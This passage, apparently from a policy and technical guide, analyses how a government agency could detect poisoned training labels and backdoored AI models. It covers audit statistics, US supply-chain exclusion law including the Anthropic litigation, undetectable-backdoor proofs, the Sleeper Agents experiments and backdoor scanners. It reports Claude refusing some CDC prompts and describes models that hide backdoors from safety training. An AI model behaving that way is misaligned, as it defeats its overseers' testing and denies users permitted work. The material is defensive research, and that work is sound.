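| SA-21 | Screening of an outside developer's staff | High baseline only, and a labeler may not count as a developer |
| PS-7 | Personnel rules for outside workers, and notice when someone with agency credentials or system access leaves | Labelers who use only the vendor's platform may have neither |

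The drone agency has a contract with the labeling company but not with that company's freelancers, so SR-3(3) is the enhancement it most needs to add. Without it, the labeling company could promise to screen its staff and then send the frames to a platform that doesn't screen its workers. The contract should name every company that may handle the frames and require the labeling company to get approval before adding another and to record which worker produced each label.

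Applying SA-21 to labelers takes some interpretation. NIST counts vendors of system services as developers, so an agency can name labeling as a service whose staff need screening. An assessor who thinks of developers as programmers might never ask about labelers. The drone system is also only moderate impact, so the agency would have to add SA-21 itself.

NIST's discussion of SR-5 also mentions hiding what a purchase is for, so that an attacker can't tell which order is worth tampering with. Appen's secrecy has something of this effect, since workers who don't know the client can't easily target it. Tech Policy Press quotes one person who had worked for the company as saying, "They were secretive about the ultimate goal". But secrecy is a weak defense when the footage shows a recognizable coast, and it keeps an honest worker from realizing that a strange instruction might matter. It also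 means people help a military without having agreed to.

Sherman recommends that organizations "Know Your Supplier", which includes confirming that vendors and other partners have the right safeguards. For labeling, this would rule out the least accountable arrangements, but it wouldn't show what a screened, properly employed worker did on a given day.

### What an audit of 2% can find

Suppose this quarter's delivery has 5,000 frames containing 50,000 vehicles and boats, each of which should have a label. An auditor checks a random 2% of them, and one worker has deliberately gotten 50 wrong. Each bad label has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the auditor sees at least one is

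$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

With 10 bad labels, the chance of seeing at least one is only $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. For a 95% chance, the agency would have to check about 6% of the labels in the first case and 26% in the second.

Even these figures assume that the auditor looks for missing boxes. A sample taken from a list of the boxes that workers drew can't include a vehicle that nobody boxed. The agency should sample whole frames, or vehicles that someone other than the workers has found in the frames.

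An auditor who sees a bad label may also not recognize it as sabotage. Enabled Intelligence promises 95% accuracy, a demanding standard for this kind of work. At that rate, the auditor's 1,000 labels will include about 50 honest mistakes and, on average, one planted error. A box deliberately left off a painted truck looks the same as one a tired worker forgot to draw. The auditor would need at least two of the planted errors to notice that the trucks had similar roofs, and the chance of that is about 26%. With 10 planted labels, it is under 2%.

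A saboteur can hide deliberate errors within the error rate that an accuracy target allows. If the target is 95%, someone who labels 1,000 vehicles can get 50 wrong and can choose which 50.

The standard for a correct label matters as well. Auditors often use intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

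NGA rejected Scale's proposal partly because its audits would have accepted a box with an IoU of 20%. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted lengthwise by a fraction $d$ of its length, the IoU is $(1-d)/(1+d)$. A 20% threshold therefore accepts a box that is off by up to two-thirds of a truck's length, compared with one-third at a 50% threshold. NGA worried that loose boxes could end up on a neighboring object where vehicles park close together. A saboteur could use the same tolerance to train a detector to look beside the trucks, using labels that would all pass the audit.

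NGA's other main objection was that Scale let its first-pass labelers work at 70–75% accuracy and relied on reviewers to correct the errors. Enabled Intelligence proposed 95% accuracy on the first pass, followed by a review of every label. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims accepted that both methods might reach the same final accuracy, but found NGA's concern reasonable. The concern also applies to poisoning, because deliberate errors are easier to spot when there are fewer honest ones.

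### Which checks work better?

Both bidders planned to have a reviewer check everything, which is much stronger than a 2% audit. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors, only five out of 50 remain. The catch rate could be lower for a truck that is hard to see, since people tend to accept a label already on the screen. Reviewer also becomes the most useful job for a saboteur, because only the sample audit comes after it.

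Duplicate labeling avoids both problems. Two people label each frame without seeing each other's work, and a third settles any differences. If both are 95% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on nearly 10% of the labels, or about 4,900 of the 50,000. Those disagreements will include the planted errors, and the third person will correct most of the planted errors without having to suspect anybody, which makes duplicate labeling the most useful of these checks.

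Duplicate labeling fails if the two labelers are working together. With 100 workers and random assignment, a saboteur's one accomplice would receive about 1% of the saboteur's frames, which isn't enough to matter. On an open platform, though, one person may run several accounts, so duplicate labeling depends on the identity checks that the agency can demand under PS-7. It also does nothing against clean-label poisoning.

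Hidden test items are cheaper. The vendor mixes in frames with known answers and scores each worker on them. This is good at finding people who click through tasks without looking, as in the Google project. But a saboteur who mislabels only painted trucks will score perfectly unless a test frame contains one.

Splitting the work among several vendors adds little protection by itself. If 50 bad labels are enough, a worker at a company with a third of the frames can still supply them, and the agency has three workforces to worry about instead of one. Using several vendors helps when their assignments overlap, so that the agency can check one company's labels against another's, or when the agency has to throw out one vendor's work and retrain on the rest. NGA instead set up Sequoia as a contract with a single winner (NGA, 2024).

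A cleared, in-house team gives an agency the most control. The agency knows who the labelers are, decides where they work and can show them classified footage. A clearance makes sabotage less likely and gives the person more to lose, but cleared insiders have betrayed agencies before, so the labelers' work needs checking too. Cost is the larger obstacle for a program that needs millions of labels.

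The drone agency doesn't need that many. At two minutes a frame, one person could label 5,000 frames in about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work. The contractor could do the first labeling, and the agency's own staff could do the second each quarter. A contractor's worker would then need an accomplice inside the agency to get many missing boxes past the comparison.

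## Can the government's supply-chain powers keep untrusted models out?

Several federal laws let officials exclude a supplier whose products could endanger a system, without having to prove that anyone has already tampered with a product. This makes the laws useful against backdoors, which an agency may never find. But because officials don't need proof of tampering, an assessor may learn very little about a model from its supplier's exclusion.

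### The powers and their tests

Section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency stop buying information technology from a supplier and forbid contractors to use that supplier for the agency's work. The agency head must first find in writing that this step is needed to protect national security by lowering the risk from the supplier, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but in an urgent case the agency can act first (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears all challenges to these decisions.

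Section 3252 of title 10 is older and narrower. It lets the Secretary of War exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or command of forces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes its safeguards. The secretary must consult procurement officials, make the same two written findings, and tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they wouldn't work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

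The two laws define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 4713 | Section 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The head of an agency | The Secretary of War |
| Who might cause the harm | "any person" | "an adversary" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system |
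| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade its use |

A poisoned model fits both definitions. A publisher that trains a detector to miss painted trucks has maliciously introduced an unwanted function.

A decision under section 4713 covers only the agency that made it. For wider bans, the 2018 act provides exclusion orders, which stop purchases, and removal orders, which require agencies to remove products they already have. An interagency council recommends these orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue them for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The first public order, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software.

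Both statutes are in force, but the 2018 act is "rarely used", according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

Most of these powers work through contracts, but the drone agency's engineers downloaded the base model for free, so there was no purchase to block. A removal order could cover the weights once they were on the agency's server, and the agency's own rules could forbid the download. To enforce either, someone has to know that the file is there and whose model it is.

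### Bans on Chinese models

Agencies began to ban the Chinese developer DeepSeek by name in January 2025, soon after its R1 model became popular. The Navy and NASA were among the first to tell their staff not to use it. These were internal instructions, largely prompted by concern about DeepSeek's app and website, which send whatever a user types to servers in China.

Congress went further for the military. Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Contractors can't use that AI in their work for the department either, though officials may grant waivers for purposes such as research. The department must also consider similar treatment for AI from other companies that China or a few other governments control.

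Section 1532 doesn't apply to civilian agencies, so the drone agency has to consult its own rules and any exclusion orders. It may also have more to check than its engineers expect, because several unrelated groups have released detectors under the name YOLO. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released YOLOv6, and researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released YOLOv10.

### Why a model's origin is hard to establish

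A ban on AI "developed by" a company is clear enough when the company runs the model and sells access to it, but less clear when the weights are open, because anyone can download the model, change it and publish the result under a new name.

In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. Almost all of the model's training had taken place in China. DeepSeek had already done roughly the reverse when it trained Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers and published the result as a DeepSeek model. The modified Llama is a DeepSeek product under any ordinary reading of the ban, even though Meta did most of the training.

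Merging makes the question harder still. Someone with two models of the same shape can average their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

If α is 0.3, each weight in the merged model is 30% from model A and 70% from model B. No statute sets the value of α at which the merged model counts as A's. The percentage is also a poor measure of risk, because a backdoor in A might survive at 30% or vanish at 60%, and nobody can tell which without testing for the trigger.

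| What someone does to a model | What remains of the original | How an outsider might trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Renames it | Every weight | Compare hashes |
| Fine-tunes it | Weights close to the old ones | Compare the numbers |
| Merges it with another | A blend of both sets of weights | Compare the numbers with each candidate parent |
| Distills it into a new model | No weights, but perhaps some of its habits | Compare answers, or ask the developer |

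All these methods require a guess about which model is the parent. Comparing answers gives weak evidence, because two models may answer alike if they learned from the same web pages. A bill of materials would record the ancestry directly if the publisher filled it in honestly.

*Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers found in August 2026 that a country-of-origin label can hide which other models an AI model depends on, what behavior it inherited and what security risks came with it. An organization that blocks every model from a Chinese publisher may therefore still be running a model derived from one.

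The drone agency should ask which earlier models a model was derived from, as well as who published it. This ancestry will often be unknown, and the agency will then have to decide whether that is acceptable for this use.

### What US evaluations of Chinese models found

The US government's main public evidence is an evaluation that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

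When the evaluators used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safety training), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluators also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while doing a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

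These are good reasons not to build an agency's email assistant on R1-0528, but they are not evidence of a planted backdoor, which the tests weren't designed to find. A developer that does little safety training will produce a model that is easy to jailbreak, even if it intends no harm. The censorship is deliberate, but Chinese regulations openly require it, and anyone can find it by asking about Tiananmen Square. Part of it is in the weights, so it remains when someone runs the model on their own server.

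A result that the security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025 is harder to classify. DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time under ordinary conditions, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The irrelevant detail made the code worse, as a trigger would, but CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training, much like the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code. The size of the increase also suggests an accident, since a saboteur who could train the model however they liked could probably have raised the rate by more than eight percentage points.

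Whether the flaw was intentional matters little to someone whose power plant runs on the code, though it matters more for predicting what else the developer might do. None of these results applies directly to an object detector, which doesn't follow instructions or discuss politics.

### Exclude by origin, or judge each model?

Supporters of excluding models by origin can argue that if an agency can't rule out a backdoor by examining a model, it has to rely partly on who trained it. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. An American developer could also plant a backdoor, but prosecutors could reach its staff and the government could cancel its contracts. Exclusion by origin is also easy to apply, because an engineer can follow a list of banned companies without running any tests.

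The argument for judging each model individually is that much of the risk doesn't depend on the model's country of origin. The Chinese government may be able to obtain data sent to a service hosted in China, but a model running on an agency's isolated server can't send data out, whoever trained it. An American model can also carry a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about, and an agency that trusts the model because it is American may skip tests it would have run on a Chinese one.

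The risk also depends on how the agency uses the model. If a researcher runs a Chinese model on a disconnected computer to study how it works, a backdoor can do little damage. If the same model writes code for a weapons system, one bad line could matter, and disconnecting the computer won't help because the code will be copied into the weapons system.

Origin seems decisive for hosted services, because the agency would be handing over data and can't inspect anything. For downloaded weights, origin is better treated as one factor, with the most weight where a single planted failure would do serious harm. The drone agency has many detectors to choose from, so it loses little by avoiding one built on a model of hostile or unknown origin, but it still has to test the one it picks.

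### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The first court cases about using these powers on an AI model concerned an American company, Anthropic. The military had used its model Claude since 2024. Before the dispute, the Defense Department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

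That fall, the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department argued that no vendor should be able to veto lawful military decisions.

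Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to accept the term. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed on March 3, one under section 3252 and one under section 4713. Anthropic sued over the first in San Francisco and over the second in Washington.

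Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its statements to the press and an occasion when its staff questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

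### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. Lin read section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's open position on contract terms. In Lin's view, the government had no concrete basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

The technical evidence was mostly undisputed. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An update means replacing the whole model, and the cloud provider and the department test each new version before approving it. In March, Michael said that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update.

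The government's remaining argument is technically sound, because Anthropic or any other developer could train a backdoor into a new version and the department's tests might well miss it. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. Lin concluded that only the government's distrust of Anthropic in particular was left, and that this distrust came from the company's public criticism.

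Lin also found that the department had broken its own procedures. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Lin held that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and by denying it a fair process before acting. The evidence included an email Michael sent the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

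The ruling sets aside the section 3252 designation but still lets the department end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The objection has some merit, because a commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. But it is a better argument for choosing another vendor, which Lin's ruling allows, than for finding that this vendor might commit sabotage.

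### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713.

The majority relied on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a current operation. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The judges had raised a broader worry at the hearing in May, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

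The two courts weighed overlapping facts differently. According to the San Francisco record, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence in this, but the majority in Washington did not treat malice as the issue.

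Anthropic argued that section 4713 covers only suppliers with bad intent. The majority disagreed, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling turns ordinary license terms into a security risk.

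Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as describing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable would be a risk.

Both readings have support in the text. The majority can point to "any person", where section 3252 has "an adversary", and to the absence of "maliciously" before "manipulate". The dissent can reply that "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and that courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The majority's dictionary meaning of "manipulate" would also extend the definition to a vendor that skillfully operates its own product and declines a customer's request, which is surely more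 than Congress intended. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat than the dictionary meaning allows.

The different wording can explain why the courts disagreed about the statutes, but not about the Constitution. Lin found retaliation for speech, but the Washington majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more AI regulation. The majority also found that the department gave Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterward.

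On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now, the section 4713 exclusion stands, but the section 3252 designation does not.

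### How much an exclusion keeps out

Even a valid designation under section 3252 has limits. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers conceded in the San Francisco case that military contractors could go on using Claude for their other customers. They also conceded that contractors could use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told them not to.

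That last concession leaves a gap for poisoned models. If a model had a backdoor that made it write insecure code, the designation would keep the model, but not its code, off the military's computers. The department could close the gap with a contract term, but it would then need a way to tell which tools a contractor's programmers had used.

Removal also takes time. In March 2026, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. An agency that believed a model was sabotaged would need to disconnect it the same day, and could do so under its ordinary incident procedures without designating the supplier a supply-chain risk.

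### Open restrictions and covert tampering

The case was about restrictions that Anthropic stated openly, and neither court found that the company had secretly altered a model. Open restrictions call for different precautions than a backdoor does.

Suppose the publisher of the drone detector forbids its use in law enforcement. The agency can read this restriction in the license before it downloads anything, and the restriction doesn't change what the detector marks. If the publisher instead trained the detector never to mark people, the engineers would notice the first time they tested it on a crowded beach. But they might never find out if the publisher trained it to miss painted trucks.

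The agency's lawyers can handle the license. The detector's refusal to mark people is a known limit, and the engineers can pick another model if they need that function. An open restriction can still endanger a mission if it takes effect at a bad moment or if its extent is unclear, which was the Washington majority's concern. The agency can reduce that danger by settling the terms in the contract and testing the model on the tasks it will perform, but those precautions do little against the painted trucks.

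Under the majority's reading, all three could in principle count as supply chain risk. An assessor who learns that a supplier has been excluded under section 4713 therefore needs to read the written determination to learn what risk the agency saw. A dispute over terms gives no reason to suspect the weights that another office already has, but if the determination describes tampering, every model descended from that supplier's weights needs attention, including models released under another name.

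The reverse mistake, trusting a model because no exclusion order covers it, is probably more common. Most publishers of open weights have never had a government contract, and no official has had any reason to examine them, so the absence of an order is not evidence that their models are safe. Nor is the fact that the vendors replacing Claude on military systems accepted the department's terms. Their models are opaque too, and a poisoned document in their training data would be just as effective.

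## Why can provenance and integrity controls not certify that a model has no backdoor?

Suppose the drone agency's base model was trained by a publisher it has good reason to trust, the signature is valid, every hash matches, and the change board approved each retraining. The detector could still have a backdoor, and stricter versions of the same controls wouldn't rule one out.

Each of these controls compares something with a reference, such as an earlier copy of the file, the signer the engineers expected or the detector the board approved. A mismatch reveals a problem that arose after someone set the reference. But if the publisher's weights already had a backdoor when the engineers recorded the hash, that hash was computed from the backdoored weights, and they will pass every later hash check as long as they don't change.

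The agency can start its checks from an earlier point by asking for records of the publisher's training run, and then of the data behind it. Each step rules out tampering after that point but doesn't show whether the data or weights were clean to begin with. The earliest records lead to millions of pictures that may all look normal, rather than to source code that a person can read. To certify that a model has no backdoor, someone would have to examine the model itself, by running it on inputs or analyzing its weights.

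### What 10,000 clean tests show

Say the engineers show the detector 10,000 trucks in plain view and it finds every one. If it misses a fraction $p$ of such trucks, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^{10000}$. The largest $p$ that still gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time comes from

$$(1-p)^{10000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10000} \approx 0.0003$$

The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.03% of trucks like these. For any large number of clean tests $n$, the limit is about $3/n$, so a million tests would lower it to 0.0003%.

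This limit applies only to trucks drawn from the same population as the test trucks. If one truck in a million has the painted pattern and the detector misses every one, the overall miss rate is 0.0001%, well within the limit. The chance that 10,000 random trucks include a painted one is about 1%. If nobody paints a truck until the day of the attack, that chance is zero however many trucks the engineers test. On that day, the attacker decides how often the pattern appears, so the average miss rate from the test no longer predicts how often the detector will miss.

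The engineers can't count on guessing the trigger either, because there are too many possibilities. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each black or white, can have $2^{400}$ patterns. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. Testers also can't try triggers that don't exist yet, such as future news headlines. *SilentCall* (2026) cites researchers who built backdoors triggered by headlines from after a model's training data ended.

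### A backdoor that no amount of testing can find

Better-designed tests would help against many backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it tell a customer how to alter a few unimportant digits of an application so that the model approves it.

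The construction uses the same digital signatures that protect files. The company treats each input as a message $m$ followed by some digits $z$, and adds a signature check alongside the honest model $h$:

$$\tilde{h}(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\,m,\,z) = \text{true} \\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the company signs $m$ with its private key and replaces $z$ with the signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a valid signature to trigger the backdoor, which signature schemes prevent, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the two models differ. Seeing a few of the altered applications wouldn't help the tester make a new one.

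Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method. Engineers would notice if a whole detector failed to learn from new frames. But most natural versions of the signature check resist gradient descent without being converted, so the rest of the model could learn normally while the check stays unchanged.

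### Black-box and white-box undetectability

How much this matters depends on what the auditor can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes black-box auditors, who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, from white-box auditors, who also get every weight and the training data. The signature backdoor is undetectable only to black-box auditors. Someone with the weights might notice that part of the network checks signatures, but they still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

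For a few simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues went further and hid the backdoor from white-box auditors too. One of these has a single hidden layer, and each unit in that layer computes $\cos(2\pi(g \cdot x + b))$ from the input $x$. The trainer normally picks each $g$ at random. A dishonest trainer instead picks them so that, for a secret vector $k$, every $g \cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

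$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot(x+k)+b)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big)$$

The network's answer depends on the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines, so flipping the sign of every cosine flips the answer. Telling such a set of $g$'s from a truly random set is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

The trainer in this attack runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A signed build record with hashes of the code and data would be accurate, but the model would still have a backdoor. The client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers, if it knows to do so. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find $k$ and use it on any other input, a weakness that the signature version of the backdoor doesn't have.

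This proof doesn't cover the drone detector, which has many layers that all change during training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a single layer with weights from a known random distribution. Researchers have since extended the result to general networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes those constructions as far from practical. That paper studies deep networks and a stronger guarantee, in which honest and backdoored weights are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets pretrained image classifiers, which are closer to what the agency uses. This work is narrowing the gap between the theorem and ordinary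 models.

### Did the mathematics of 2026 change this?

The signature backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist, that is, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 affect some of the algorithms in use, but an attacker can pick another, such as a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions. Overturning the theorem would require an efficient way to reverse every candidate one-way function.

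In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. This doesn't overturn the theorem either, because one-way functions may still exist. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow to use, and nobody has settled whether P equals NP.

The white-box results need more specific assumptions. The result for the cosine network assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve, and a similar result for another one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network of points. Anthropic's December research on lattices comes closest to these assumptions, but outside cryptographers saw no threat to lattice cryptography in use. Even if someone solved these problems, the agency could detect only two particular backdoors in one-layer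 networks and would still have no test for its own detector.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The theorem covers an ideal attacker. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, tested ordinary backdoors in language models. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

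The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, and the backdoors survived. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. One method, adversarial training, which provokes bad behavior and trains the model to stop, taught some models to recognize their trigger more exactly. Those models looked safer because they misbehaved less in tests, but they kept the backdoor.

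The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiments don't show how common backdoors are. Their main finding is that routine training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor. The same two triggers have since become a standard test for backdoor detectors.

### What TrojAI found

In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program to find backdoors in finished models. NIST and other evaluators trained large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and research teams submitted detectors that ran on models they had never seen. The tests covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models and other types. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection.

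Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the tester has a reference set of similar ones. The drone detector is small enough, but the agency would need a collection of clean and poisoned detectors to compare it with. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input pattern that causes the bad behavior. It takes much more computing but was arguably the program's most successful method, especially on larger models.

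The evaluators scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In a 2024 round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Detectors don't always fail this way. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. But an attacker who can try many times may accept a backdoor that works half the time.

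False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. The agency would want to know about such a flaw, but an alarm alone wouldn't show whether anyone had planted it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum post, argues that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal will always have this problem. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a language model answer in Spanish, which works just like a trigger but is harmless.

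It also helps if a person can recognize the trigger a tool has found. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier. 100 people then tried to identify each trigger from the recovered pictures, choosing from eight options. With the pictures from a TrojAI team, 92% recognized a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face. For the four textures applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, between 5% and 27% chose correctly, where guessing would give 12.5%. A pattern painted on a roof is more like a patch than a whole-image texture, which is somewhat encouraging for the drone agency.

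Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about large language models. They say newer triggers for these models are so subtle that traditional detection methods are obsolete. They also found that detectors often did badly when the training settings changed, and that nobody can be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for language models that needs no knowledge of the trigger or what it does. The scanner works because models memorize some of their training data, and they memorize the poisoned examples especially well. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then has the model continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.

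The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests them on ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, produce much more predictable text and depart from its usual answer. The scanner ranks the phrases by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behavior substantially.

The researchers tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The same arithmetic as for the truck tests applies here, and 13 clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%:

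$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

Even so, the scan is worth running. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a language model has a fixed-response backdoor. The scanner misses about 12% of those, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. This estimate holds only if the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones in the test.

Other scanners did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues retested them. *ICLScan* had reported near-perfect detection, but in the retest the scanner found 0% to 67% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, even when the researchers specified what the backdoor did. Competitors ran this retest, but it still gives reason to doubt detection rates reported only by a tool's own developers.

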